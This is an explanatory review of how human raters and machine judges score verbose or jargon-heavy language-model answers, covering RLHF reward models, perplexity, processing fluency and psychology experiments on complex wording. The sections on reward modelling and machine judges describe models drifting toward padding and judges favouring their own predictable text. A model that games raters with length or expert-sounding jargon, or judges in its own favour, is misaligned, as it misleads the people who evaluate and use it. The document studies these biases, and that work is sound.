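# How human raters judge verbose or jargon-laden answers from language models

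## What raters are asked to do, and what counts as verbose or jargon-laden

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, use human raters to score the models' answers or choose between them. Some raters are crowdworkers paid per task, some are doctors or lawyers paid by the hour, and some are members of the public who vote without pay. Developers use the judgements to compare models and to train new ones. Many of the answers raters read are longer than the question called for, or too technical for the person asking to use, and study findings differ on whether raters score such answers lower or higher.

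Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. One model answers, "Cold makes the starch in bread firm up faster, so a loaf goes stale sooner in the fridge than on the counter. It will keep for a few days in a bread bin, or longer in the freezer."

Another model answers: "This is an interesting question, and one that many people ask. The staling of bread is a complex process that involves several factors. The principal mechanism is starch retrogradation: gelatinised amylopectin recrystallises, and refrigeration temperatures accelerate the kinetics of this transformation. In other words, refrigerated bread stales more rapidly than bread held under ambient conditions. For short-term storage a bread bin is therefore advisable, whereas freezing is the recommended modality for longer-term preservation."

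Both answers are correct and give the same advice, but the padded one uses 73 words and the plain one uses 41. Someone who only wants to know where to put the loaf would probably choose the plain answer. A rater who can't tell whether either answer is correct might choose the padded one because it sounds like a food scientist wrote it. The choice depends largely on the rater's task, instructions, and available time.

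### Four ways to record a judgement

In the simplest format, raters give each answer a score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to rate each answer from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), to imagine that they had sent the question themselves, and to apply whatever criteria they thought important. The raters saw two answers at a time but scored each separately, so they could give both the same score. Instructions this loose let a rater's taste in prose directly affect the score.

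A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. Some projects allow ties and others do not. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public collection of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters six steps, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. Raters could reject both answers as invalid, but if they found two good answers equal, they still had to choose one. Ties could arise only afterwards, when the researchers averaged the three judgements that agreed best and rounded the result. A pair could then score zero if raters had slight preferences in opposite directions. When two answers have the same content, a rater who cannot choose a tie has little besides wording and length on which to base a preference.

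Projects may also collect a separate score for each quality, so that a rater can mark an answer as both correct and long-winded. The raters in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) moved one slider per quality, and those of Wang and colleagues scored correctness, clarity, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness before they ranked the pair. However, raters do not fully separate the qualities. When Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different question, raters correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although an off-topic answer can be factually correct. Checklists also affect overall scores. Raters who had just checked for a list of errors, including repetition, gave overall scores that in almost every case tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who had seen no list.

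In a public vote, nobody hires or instructs the raters. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known such site, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for neither. Because the visitor wrote the question, they know what the answer is for, while a hired rater usually has to guess.

### Who the raters are, and how long they have

Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Hosking and colleagues hired native English speakers through Prolific, a British platform for online work. Recruitment has been moving towards experts, who now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour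 to Train Models*.

Pay varies widely. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives an average of $105 an hour for the training jobs that the recruiter Mercor fills, and $50 for generalists who review AI search output. Outlier, which Scale AI owns, advertises up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to the researcher Julián Posada in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Google's contract raters in the United States earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Advertised rates can overstate what workers earn, because some of their time may be unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South went unpaid for about a third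 of their hours.

Of these conditions, time bears most directly on long answers. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence per pair for overall scores and report median earnings of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater finished a pair in about 80 seconds. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 raters assessed feedback on short pieces of fiction and took a median of 82.3 seconds per example. Employers' limits are somewhat longer. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces the testimony of a Google rater who had ten minutes for each task. An earlier Bloomberg investigation, quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans*, found deadlines as short as three minutes. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client who sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for any that ran over.

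Raters have a lot to read within these limits. In the NVIDIA collection, the conversation before the final answers averages 2,638 characters, and each answer averages 1,695. Comparing two answers therefore means reading some 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words. That takes an ordinary reader around four minutes, not counting time to check facts. Raters paid per comparison earn less per hour when answers contain unneeded sentences.

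Some raters lack the expertise to check an answer's facts, however much time they have. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told its contractor GlobalLogic in December 2024 that raters should stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and should rate the parts they understood. Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. That is reasonable, but needless technical terms could sway these raters the most, because a rater who cannot follow the content has to judge mostly by how it is presented.

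Developers also shape raters' taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection. Preferences gathered this way partly reflect what the researchers liked.

### Length, verbosity, technical density and jargon

Length is the number of words or characters in an answer, which a program can count without regard to meaning. Information content is how much of the answer bears on the question. Verbosity means words beyond what the question needs, so a long answer to a hard question may have none. In the padded answer about bread, the first 23 words explain nothing, and the sentence that begins "In other words" repeats the sentence before it. The mention of amylopectin adds information that the plain answer lacks, so it is excess only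 if the person asking did not want the chemistry.

Technical density is the share of specialist terms in a text. Jargon includes only the specialist terms used where a common word would serve the intended reader as well. A food chemist needs the word "retrogradation" because it names a precise process, but for someone with a loaf in the fridge it is jargon, because "firming up" tells them as much. Using "modality" in place of "way" helps neither reader. A researcher can therefore measure technical density with a word list, but has to decide who the reader is before measuring jargon.

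Wang and colleagues asked their raters to judge verbosity relative to the question, on a scale from 1, for an answer as concise as it can be, to 5, for one that is particularly lengthy or wordy given what the prompt requested. In their guideline's example, a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose. Two answers of equal length can therefore get different ratings. For example, sixty words would be verbose for confirming that Canberra is the capital of Australia but rather short for explaining how Australia came to choose it over Sydney and Melbourne.

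This verbosity scale measures how much an answer gives relative to the question, without separating padding from detail. An answer can earn a 5 through repetition or through rich and insightful content. Padding lowers the separate clarity rating, where raters tick boxes for irrelevant information and for repetition.

The guideline treats technical language similarly. Its complexity scale runs from words that a child under six could follow to the professional language of a lawyer or a doctor. Raters take points off for clarity because of a high value on this scale only when the answer is very hard for an average adult to understand and a much more accessible answer was possible.

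When raters choose between two answers, the guideline puts helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Verbosity and complexity come last and in most cases should have no direct effect, but a rater who considers two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter. These rules seem to favour the plain answer about bread, but a rater could still prefer the other one, because the guideline also favours answers that add clarity through relevant explanation, and the rater could see the sentence about amylopectin that way.

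These raters often mentioned length when they explained their choices. Each wrote a sentence or two of justification, and 31.2% of the justifications contained a word about length or detail, compared with 9.2% for simplicity or complexity and 49.4% for correctness. The counts group "concise" with "comprehensive", so they don't show whether raters preferred shorter or longer answers. Even a preference for short answers in these data could not be clearly attributed to the raters' own taste, since the tie rule asks for short answers. The scores that Hosking and colleagues collected, with no rule about length, come closer to showing what raters like when left to themselves.

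### How preferences train a model

Raters' taste matters beyond the rating page because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use the recorded preferences to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. The developers then have a language model write several answers to each of many prompts (four, in the runs of Wang and colleagues), score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

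Even a slight preference for length among raters can make a language model more verbose. Suppose raters chose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A reward model that fitted their choices exactly would score the longer answer 0.2 points higher in each such pair, and training would push the language model towards longer answers wherever length carried no other penalty. Not every rating is used for training. Google says its contract raters help to measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, according to Futurism, whereas work on Outlier often feeds into RLHF, according to Nieman Lab.

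### Extra words as a signal and as a cost

Raters could plausibly favour a padded or technical answer or mark it down. They might favour it because extra words suggest effort and long words suggest expertise. A rater with eighty seconds cannot look up how starch behaves, but can notice that an answer sounds knowledgeable. Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts and so tend to judge by surface properties, and that complex language might lead them to believe that the source is knowledgeable and the content true. Their figures support at least the premise that facts are hard to check. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

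The opposite expectation is that extra words irritate raters, who must put effort into reading them, perhaps against a clock, and get nothing for it. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a similar maxim of conversation, that a speaker should be as informative as the occasion requires and no more. On this view, raters prefer the plain answer because it is easy to take in. Psychologists call that felt ease processing fluency. It is distinct from model fluency, which is how grammatical, natural and predictable a generated text is.

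Both forces may affect the same raters. When Hosking and colleagues plotted overall scores against length, raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, after which scores fell. The initial rise is hard to interpret because the answers were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides of whatever length the models produced, and the longer ones may have contained more of what the prompt asked for. The same doubt applies to the much larger voting records in which longer answers tend to win. To resolve it, an experimenter has to compare answers that differ only in wording, as the two answers about bread very nearly do.

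## Theory: fluent for a model and easy for a reader are different things

The padded answer about bread contains the words "gelatinised amylopectin recrystallises". They are grammatical, and a language model trained on food science would predict them easily, but most people would have to read them twice.

Researchers use "fluency" to mean different things. In rating guides, it is a criterion that raters score, usually based on grammar and natural phrasing. In work on language models, it often means how probable the words are according to a model. Psychologists who write about processing fluency mean the ease that a reader feels. A text can therefore be highly probable according to a model and still be hard to read.

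### What rating guides count as fluent

Published rating guides define fluency differently. Hosking and colleagues asked raters only whether an answer was grammatically incorrect or contained spelling mistakes. They based their criteria on the reasons raters gave for their scores in earlier research, but dropped ease of understanding as overly subjective. Raters found fluency errors in fewer than 1% of the answers, and these errors made no measurable contribution to the overall scores. If models rarely made such mistakes even in 2023, a criterion limited to grammar and spelling can hardly separate one answer from another.

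Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used a five-point scale based on how much problems hinder the reader. A text gets a 3 if problems make the reader slow down or re-read in places, and a 5 if nothing makes the reader pause. Their guide also includes the rule: "Dense, jargon-heavy prose is fully fluent if it is grammatical and coherent." Under that rule, the phrase containing "amylopectin" gets a 5, although a reader who knows no chemistry would pause at the word, which suggests a 3.

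The two rules are consistent only if the rater imagines a reader who knows the terms. That assumption is fair for some of the texts Anand and colleagues had in mind, such as scientific abstracts, but poor for a question from the general public. A rater who applied the rule to the two answers about bread would probably give both full marks.

In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o-mini rate "how fluent the response reads" from 0 to 5 and rate clarity separately. They also computed standard readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length, and then grouped the measures that rose and fell together. On answers from Chatbot Arena, the fluency scores fell into one group with clarity and appropriateness of tone, and the readability formulas fell outside it. The fluency scores evidently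 reflected something other than short words and short sentences.

Readability formulas do not measure how easy a text feels to read either. "Retrogradation" has five syllables for every reader, but it slows down a layperson more than a food chemist. A finding that raters "prefer fluent answers" therefore means little unless we know which rating guide they used.

### Perplexity, worked on a short sentence

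Statistical predictability has an exact measure. A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of the token that actually follows is −log₂ p, in bits. A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/8 carries 3. Perplexity averages the surprisal over all N tokens and turns the average back into a number of choices:

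perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token i | all earlier tokens))

Take the sentence "Bread goes stale quickly", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the words these invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| goes | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| stale | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| quickly | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The surprisals add up to 12 bits, the average is 3, and the perplexity is 2³ = 8. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among eight equally likely words. If "purple", with a probability of 1/8,192, replaces "stale" and the rest stays the same, the total rises to 24 bits and the perplexity to 64.

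Jargon can have lower perplexity than plain wording. Suppose a technical passage on stale bread continues with either "starch retrogradation" or "starch firms up", and "starch" has a probability of 1/16 in both cases. The model then gives "retrogradation" a probability of 1/4, because food scientists often use that term. It gives "firms" only 1/256, and then "up" 1/8. The technical version totals 6 bits over two words, for a perplexity of 8, while the plain version totals 15 bits over three words, for a perplexity of 32.

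The numbers are invented, but the reasoning behind them applies generally. A technical term usually has one fixed form, while a plain explanation can take many (the starch firms up, hardens, sets again), so the model spreads its probability across them. A reader who has never seen the word "retrogradation" cannot predict it or understand it when it appears. Perplexity depends on the model's training and does not measure either difficulty.

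A model trained mostly on English may also give low probabilities to a sentence in another language that any native speaker reads with ease. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) treats high perplexity as the sign that a text is unfamiliar to the model, and examines whether it can explain why machine judges favour answers in some languages over others.

Predictable padding can lower perplexity while adding to the reader's effort, because perplexity is an average and effort is closer to a sum. Suppose "Bread goes stale quickly" is preceded by eight stock words of the kind that open so many chatbot answers, each with a probability of 1/2. The total surprisal rises from 12 bits to 20, but the average over the twelve words falls from 3 bits to 1.67, and the perplexity from 8 to about 3.2. The sentence is now more fluent by this measure, although the reader has three times as many words to read.

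### Predictability and reading time

Predictability does matter to human readers. John Hale proposed surprisal theory in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), and Roger Levy developed it in *Expectation-Based Syntactic Comprehension* (2008). According to the theory, a word takes longer to process the less probable it is in its context. Readers should therefore pass over "stale" quickly in the example above and slow down at "purple". Experimenters test these predictions by tracking eye movements or by having people press a button to bring up each new word.

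The probability in the theory is the reader's own, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers usually use a language model's probabilities instead. A better language model can be a worse substitute, as Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023). They used the surprisal of each model in two families, GPT-Neo and OPT, to predict how long people had spent on the words of two collections of ordinary prose. Within each family, the larger models had lower perplexity but predicted the reading times worse.

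Larger models assigned too little surprisal to names, which people read more slowly than the models predicted, and too much to small grammatical words. Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models memorising sequences from their training text. A model that has memorised which names usually appear together will predict a surname that most readers do not expect.

A follow-up by Oh, Yue and Schuler, *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data Amount, and Surprisal's Fit to Reading Times* (2024), found that the mismatch between large models and human readers was strongest for the rarest words, which large models predicted too accurately. This is relevant to jargon because many specialist terms are rare words. The texts in these experiments were not technical, so the results do not show how large the gap is when a layperson reads about amylopectin,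 but it is probably at least as large as in the texts tested.

Later work has softened the contrast between large models and people. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, derived next-word probabilities from the intermediate layers of large models instead of the final one. These probabilities matched human reading data as well as or better than those from smaller models. Large models may therefore contain something like a human reader's expectations in their intermediate layers. But researchers normally calculate perplexity from the final layer, so the warning about perplexity still applies.

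Reading time also reflects only part of a rater's experience. A rater may read a sentence at normal speed and then realise that it meant nothing to them, or read one slowly because it is interesting.

### How felt ease becomes a judgement

Psychologists who study processing fluency use misattribution to explain why ease of reading affects whether people like or believe a text, a question surprisal theory does not address. Readers can feel that a text is easy or hard to read without knowing why. The cause might be the wording, the typeface, tiredness, or having seen the sentence before, but readers tend to attribute the feeling to whatever they are judging at the time. They take ease as a sign of truth when judging a claim, and may take it as a sign of quality or competence when judging the writing or the writer.

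Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether ease of reading affects judgments of truth in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999). They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People called the easily visible statements true more often than chance, and the less visible ones about as often as chance. The colour of a statement doesn't affect whether it is true, so the ease of reading must have affected the answers.

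Treating a statement's ease as a sign of its truth often works, because people meet true statements repeatedly and repetition makes them easier to take in. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such shortcuts serve people well as long as ease varies with what they are judging. The shortcuts become unreliable when something else makes a statement easy to take in.

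Print colour and word choice are very different things, but both can affect how easy a statement is to process. *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer, 2009) reviews experiments that varied this ease in very different ways. Visual clarity, simple sounds and a preceding hint about the meaning all made people more inclined to accept a statement as true. Plain wording probably has the same effect, though showing that requires experiments on wording itself, such as Oppenheimer's of 2006.

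The effect shrinks when readers notice another cause for the difficulty. For example, someone who sees that the screen is smeared blames the smear instead of the text. For raters, this may matter as much as the effect itself, because a rater who struggles with "gelatinised amylopectin recrystallises" can explain the difficulty in several ways. They can blame the answer and mark it down. They can also decide that bread chemistry is hard, or that they know too little about it, in which case the difficulty gives them no reason to lower the score. They may even take the difficulty as a sign that the answer's source knows more than they do.

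The format of the task should affect whether raters blame the subject or the writing. A rater who sees only the padded answer cannot easily tell which is at fault. A rater who also sees the plain answer can tell that the same advice fits into ordinary words, so the subject is not to blame. If the misattribution account is right, needless jargon should hurt an answer more in a side-by-side comparison than when it is scored alone. The studies described so far do not test this prediction.

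When Hosking and colleagues had separate groups judge the complexity and the quality of the same answers, the two ratings had a positive correlation of 0.53. This is a problem for a cruder version of the misattribution account, in which harder text always scores lower, but it does not refute the account itself. Answers that sounded complex also tended to sound assertive, and assertiveness correlated more strongly with quality, at 0.68. An answer may also strike a rater as sophisticated without being hard to read. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that raters mark down any answer that a readability formula would score as difficult.

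### Machine judges and predictable text

A machine judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. There is no reason to think that it has a feeling of ease to misattribute, but its verdicts could depend on something similar, the probability it assigns to the text, since the same computation produces both. Developers first train these models to assign higher probability to text like their training data, which is the same as lowering its perplexity. The models might then favor predictable text when judging.

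Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this preference in 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a visitor's verdict. They had language models judge each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. For six open models, they could also calculate the perplexity of each answer given the question. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the visitors chose the first answer in each group.

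The comparison with visitors tests a simpler explanation: predictable answers may be better on average, for instance because a garbled answer is both bad and improbable. If that fully explained the result, judges and people would favour low perplexity to the same degree. In four of the six models, the verdicts followed perplexity more strongly than the votes did. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so they added models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. All of these also responded to perplexity more than people did.

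The evidence has limits. The six open judges date from 2023 and were weak even then. Nobody rewrote the answers to change their perplexity alone, so the cause could be another property that goes with low perplexity. Still, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites related work by Stureborg and colleagues, which ties familiar text to inconsistent machine scores, and by Oi and colleagues, which ties a text's likelihood to biased scores.

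Machine judges often favour their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues also drew the bolder conclusion that this self-preference is a preference for familiar text. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, and in four of the six models the effect of perplexity looked much the same whether or not the judge had written the answer.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity fully explains self-preference by comparing a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs at similar perplexity. If it did, the ratio that measures self-preference should have dropped to 1. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on a set of programming tasks and 1.03 on a set of medical ones. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to settle the question. The programming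 result is evidence against perplexity as the full explanation, but the medical result is too close to 1 to be much evidence against it. Neither result contradicts the narrower finding that judges favour predictable text more than people do.

If that finding holds for current judges, they should penalize needless jargon less than a lay reader does. "Starch retrogradation" would not lower an answer's score and might raise it, as might a stock opening. Wataoka and colleagues print an example of a human and a model judge disagreeing. A visitor had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began by saying that a language model cannot see physical objects and ended with an offer to narrow the list down, while GPT-3.5's went almost straight to the list. The visitor chose GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4, acting as judge, chose its own. Nobody can tell whether predictability was the reason without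 GPT-4's probabilities.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity texts may come from fields the judge model does not fully understand. If so, the judge behaves like a lay rater who marks down what they cannot follow, but the two have trouble with different texts. A layperson struggles with the vocabulary of food science, which appears thousands of times in a large model's training data.

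### The argument that polish has become cheap

Misattribution misleads readers when ease of reading no longer correlates with the qualities they infer from it. Zhang and colleagues argue that generative AI has broken this correlation for polished prose in general. They start from the theory of costly signals, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake. Writing articulate prose used to take education or editorial labour, so polish was an imperfect sign of competence. With language models, polish takes almost no effort, and an expert's account can now look the same as a fabrication. They argue that readers still trust polished text as if it were hard to produce, which they call the Fluency Trap.

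It is hard to dispute that language models have made polished text easier to produce, but it is less clear how much polish revealed about a writer's expertise before. Many experts write badly, and a confident amateur could always use long words. Needless jargon was probably weaker evidence of expertise than clear prose even before chatbots, because writing "modality" takes less skill than explaining a process well. The argument that polish has lost value as a sign of expertise is therefore stronger for text that is well organised and easy to read than for text that is merely technical.

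Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers do fall into the trap in an experiment with 81 people. They wrote short academic summaries on the history of silk, on matcha tea and on quantum computing. Some were accurate. Others contained invented facts, such as a "Hua Dynasty" of ancient China, but had the same tone, scholarly style and length. Participants, who said they had no expert knowledge of the topics, rated how factual each text seemed from 0 to 10. Without any further cue, the fabricated texts averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = .43).

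This shows that lay readers did badly at spotting well-written inventions, but not that the good writing misled them. All the texts were equally polished, so there are no rough versions of the same inventions for comparison. People who know nothing about matcha might have accepted a clumsy account of it just as readily. Some participants did describe using the shortcut, and one judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". Such comments make the explanation plausible, though people are not always right about what swayed them.

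Another weakness is that the study did not balance topics across its three conditions. Each participant saw one text without a cue, one with a "Made with AI" label and one with a display of verified claims. Among the texts shown without a cue, the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha, and the only true one was about quantum computing. If people are warier of claims about quantum computing, that alone would lower the true text's rating and hide some of their ability to tell true from false.

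The label condition shows why this matters. Readers who know that a machine wrote a text have another explanation for its polish, so misattribution theory predicts that they should give it less credit for being well written. With the label, fabrications scored 5.04 and true texts 6.70, which seems to fit that prediction, but the topics had also been swapped, so the fabricated text was now the one about quantum computing. All four averages would look the same if readers marked quantum computing down by 1.08 points whatever the text said, marked true texts up by 0.58 points with or without the label, and gave slightly lower scores overall when the label was present. The label may therefore have done almost nothing to help readers tell true from false.

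For people who rate model answers, the doubt about the label matters more than the main result, because they always know that a machine wrote the answers. If that knowledge were enough to make people discount polish, polished wording would mislead the general public but mostly not raters. Testing this would require giving raters the same claims in polished and unpolished wording and varying whether they know the source.

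## Psychology experiments: long words and technical terms in human writing

Years before people rated answers from language models, psychologists were rewriting texts in harder or easier words and comparing what readers thought of the versions. Oppenheimer (2006) describes the best-known experiments of this kind in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. He first polled 110 undergraduates at Stanford University. He found that 86.4% admitted to changing words in an academic essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent, and nearly two-thirds said they used a thesaurus to find more complex words. He then ran five experiments to test whether using complex words makes a writer seem more intelligent.

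### Swapping short words for long ones

Oppenheimer started with excerpts from six personal statements by applicants for graduate study in English literature. He replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in the Microsoft Word 2000 thesaurus, provided the sense matched, and made a milder version by replacing only every third such word. In the heaviest version, one applicant's hope to "learn to know literature well" became a hope to "learn to recognize literature satisfactorily".

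Each of 71 Stanford undergraduates read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the writer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Counting confidence as positive for an acceptance and negative for a rejection gives a scale from −7 to 7. Scores averaged 0.67 for the original excerpts, −0.17 for the milder rewrites and −2.1 for the heaviest. Long words did not help the weak essays, and there was no clear sign that they hurt good essays more or less than weak ones.

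But "recognize literature satisfactorily" is bad English, and readers may have objected to the misused words more than to their length. Oppenheimer saw this problem and looked for texts he had not altered himself. He found two published English translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Two independent raters considered one much more complex than the other. Thirty-nine students each read one translation and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Among those who knew the author was Descartes, the easier translation averaged 6.5 and the harder one 5.6. Among those who thought the author was anonymous, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0.

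This comparison is less relevant to jargon than it looks, because the harder translation uses mostly short words. Its grammar makes it hard to read, as in "against what were to be cautioned and what were to be done", and it is 16 words longer than the other translation. The result therefore suggests that readers penalise tangled and slightly wordy prose.

Oppenheimer ran a better test with a dissertation abstract. Out of 25 sociology abstracts, he chose the one with the largest share of words of nine or more letters, and replaced those words with short synonyms. "Dissertation" became "thesis", and "institutional development" became "societal advance". The 85 students who took part rated the author's intelligence at an average of 4.80 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. If mechanical swapping merely spoiled a text, the simplified version should have scored lower.

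### Whether difficulty explains the lower ratings

According to the theory of misattributed ease, readers feel that a text is hard and blame the writer. Oppenheimer tested this by also asking his readers how difficult each passage was to understand, then running a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. If long words lower ratings only by making a text difficult, they should make no difference among readers who found the text equally difficult.

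For the admissions essays, complexity and the admission rating had a correlation of −0.24. With difficulty held constant, it shrank to −0.14. Difficulty, however, still had a correlation of −0.25 with the rating when complexity was held constant. Mediation would produce this pattern, but so might chance. The Sobel test checks for chance by combining the t-statistics for the two steps, from wording to difficulty (t₁) and from difficulty to rating (t₂):

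z = t₁t₂ / √(t₁² + t₂²)

By convention, a result is significant if the absolute value of z is above 1.96. Oppenheimer reports a z of 2.1 for the admissions essays, 1.2 for Descartes and 0.75 for the sociology abstract. Even the 2.1 is doubtful, because the correlations he prints imply t-statistics of about 2.8 and 2.1, which give a z of only 1.7. Readers also rated the difficulty after judging the writer, so some may have called a text difficult because they already disliked it.

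Making a text harder to read without changing its words avoids both problems. Oppenheimer printed the best of the original essays in either Times New Roman or an italic version of Juice ITC, a narrow decorative font. The instructions were in the same font as the essay, so that readers would not think the applicant had chosen it. The 51 readers rated the writer's intelligence at an average of 4.50 in Times New Roman and 4.04 in Juice ITC.

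For the last experiment, Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer that was low on toner, which made the type faint and streaky. The effect reversed, with the 27 readers rating the writer's intelligence at 5.0 on average when the print was faint and 4.0 when it was normal. They were also more inclined to admit the writer of the faint copy.

Oppenheimer attributes the reversal to discounting. A reader who can see that the printer caused the difficulty stops blaming the writer for it and, in trying to be fair, overcorrects. The result supports this account because the obvious alternatives predict lower ratings. For example, if a hard-to-read page put readers in a bad mood, the faint print should have lowered the ratings just as the difficult font did.

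Oppenheimer interviewed five of the people in the font experiment, and they attributed the font to the experimenter. They too had an outside cause for the difficulty, yet the difficult font still lowered the ratings, which fits the discounting explanation less well. Oppenheimer answers that the cause has to be obvious before people discount the difficulty, but he doesn't say how obvious. He adds, from work then unpublished, that people under time pressure need a more conspicuous cause. If so, a rater with eighty seconds per pair would seldom discount the difficulty.

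The table gives the results of all five experiments. The last column gives two-sided p-values recalculated from Oppenheimer's test statistics. Each p-value is the probability of finding differences at least as large as his if the version had no effect.

| What readers saw | Readers | Easier version | Harder version | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays with long synonyms (−7 to 7) | 70 | 0.67 | −2.1 | .09 |
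| Two translations of Descartes (1 to 7) | 39 | 5.6 | 4.8 | .06 |
| Sociology abstract, simplified or original (1 to 7) | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | .05 |
| Essay in an easy or difficult font (1 to 7) | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | .10 |
| Essay in normal or faint print (1 to 7) | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | .01 |

Oppenheimer reports all five results as significant at the .05 level, using a one-sided test for the font. The first four point in the same direction, which makes them more convincing together than any is alone. Still, it is odd that they all fall so close to the threshold, since a dependable effect would normally produce some clearer results. The toner result has the lowest p-value but comes from only 27 people, and significant results from small samples often exaggerate the effect. All the participants were students at one selective university. The later experiments below test related ideas with other materials,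 so they are not direct replications, and the size of the penalty for long words remains uncertain.

### Brain scans and a meaningless equation

Other experimenters found that technical material can raise ratings. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience stops people from noticing that an explanation is poor. One example was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was circular, saying only that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. For some readers, the explanations included an irrelevant remark that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

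*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the original experiment, 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students preferred good explanations to bad ones, but rated the bad ones higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when irrelevant neuroscience was added.

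The added remark also made the explanations longer, so length might have been responsible. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two effects and found that length and neuroscience each made an explanation more satisfying. The length finding is at least as relevant to padded answers as the neuroscience finding. It agrees with older research, cited in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, in which people preferred longer explanations and explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label.

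The effect may not require hard words. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment from the same line of research in which any reference to the brain produced the effect, with or without jargon. Brain images seem to be less persuasive than text. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) failed to replicate an earlier finding that brain images make an article more persuasive, and Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little support for the idea that such images have undue influence.

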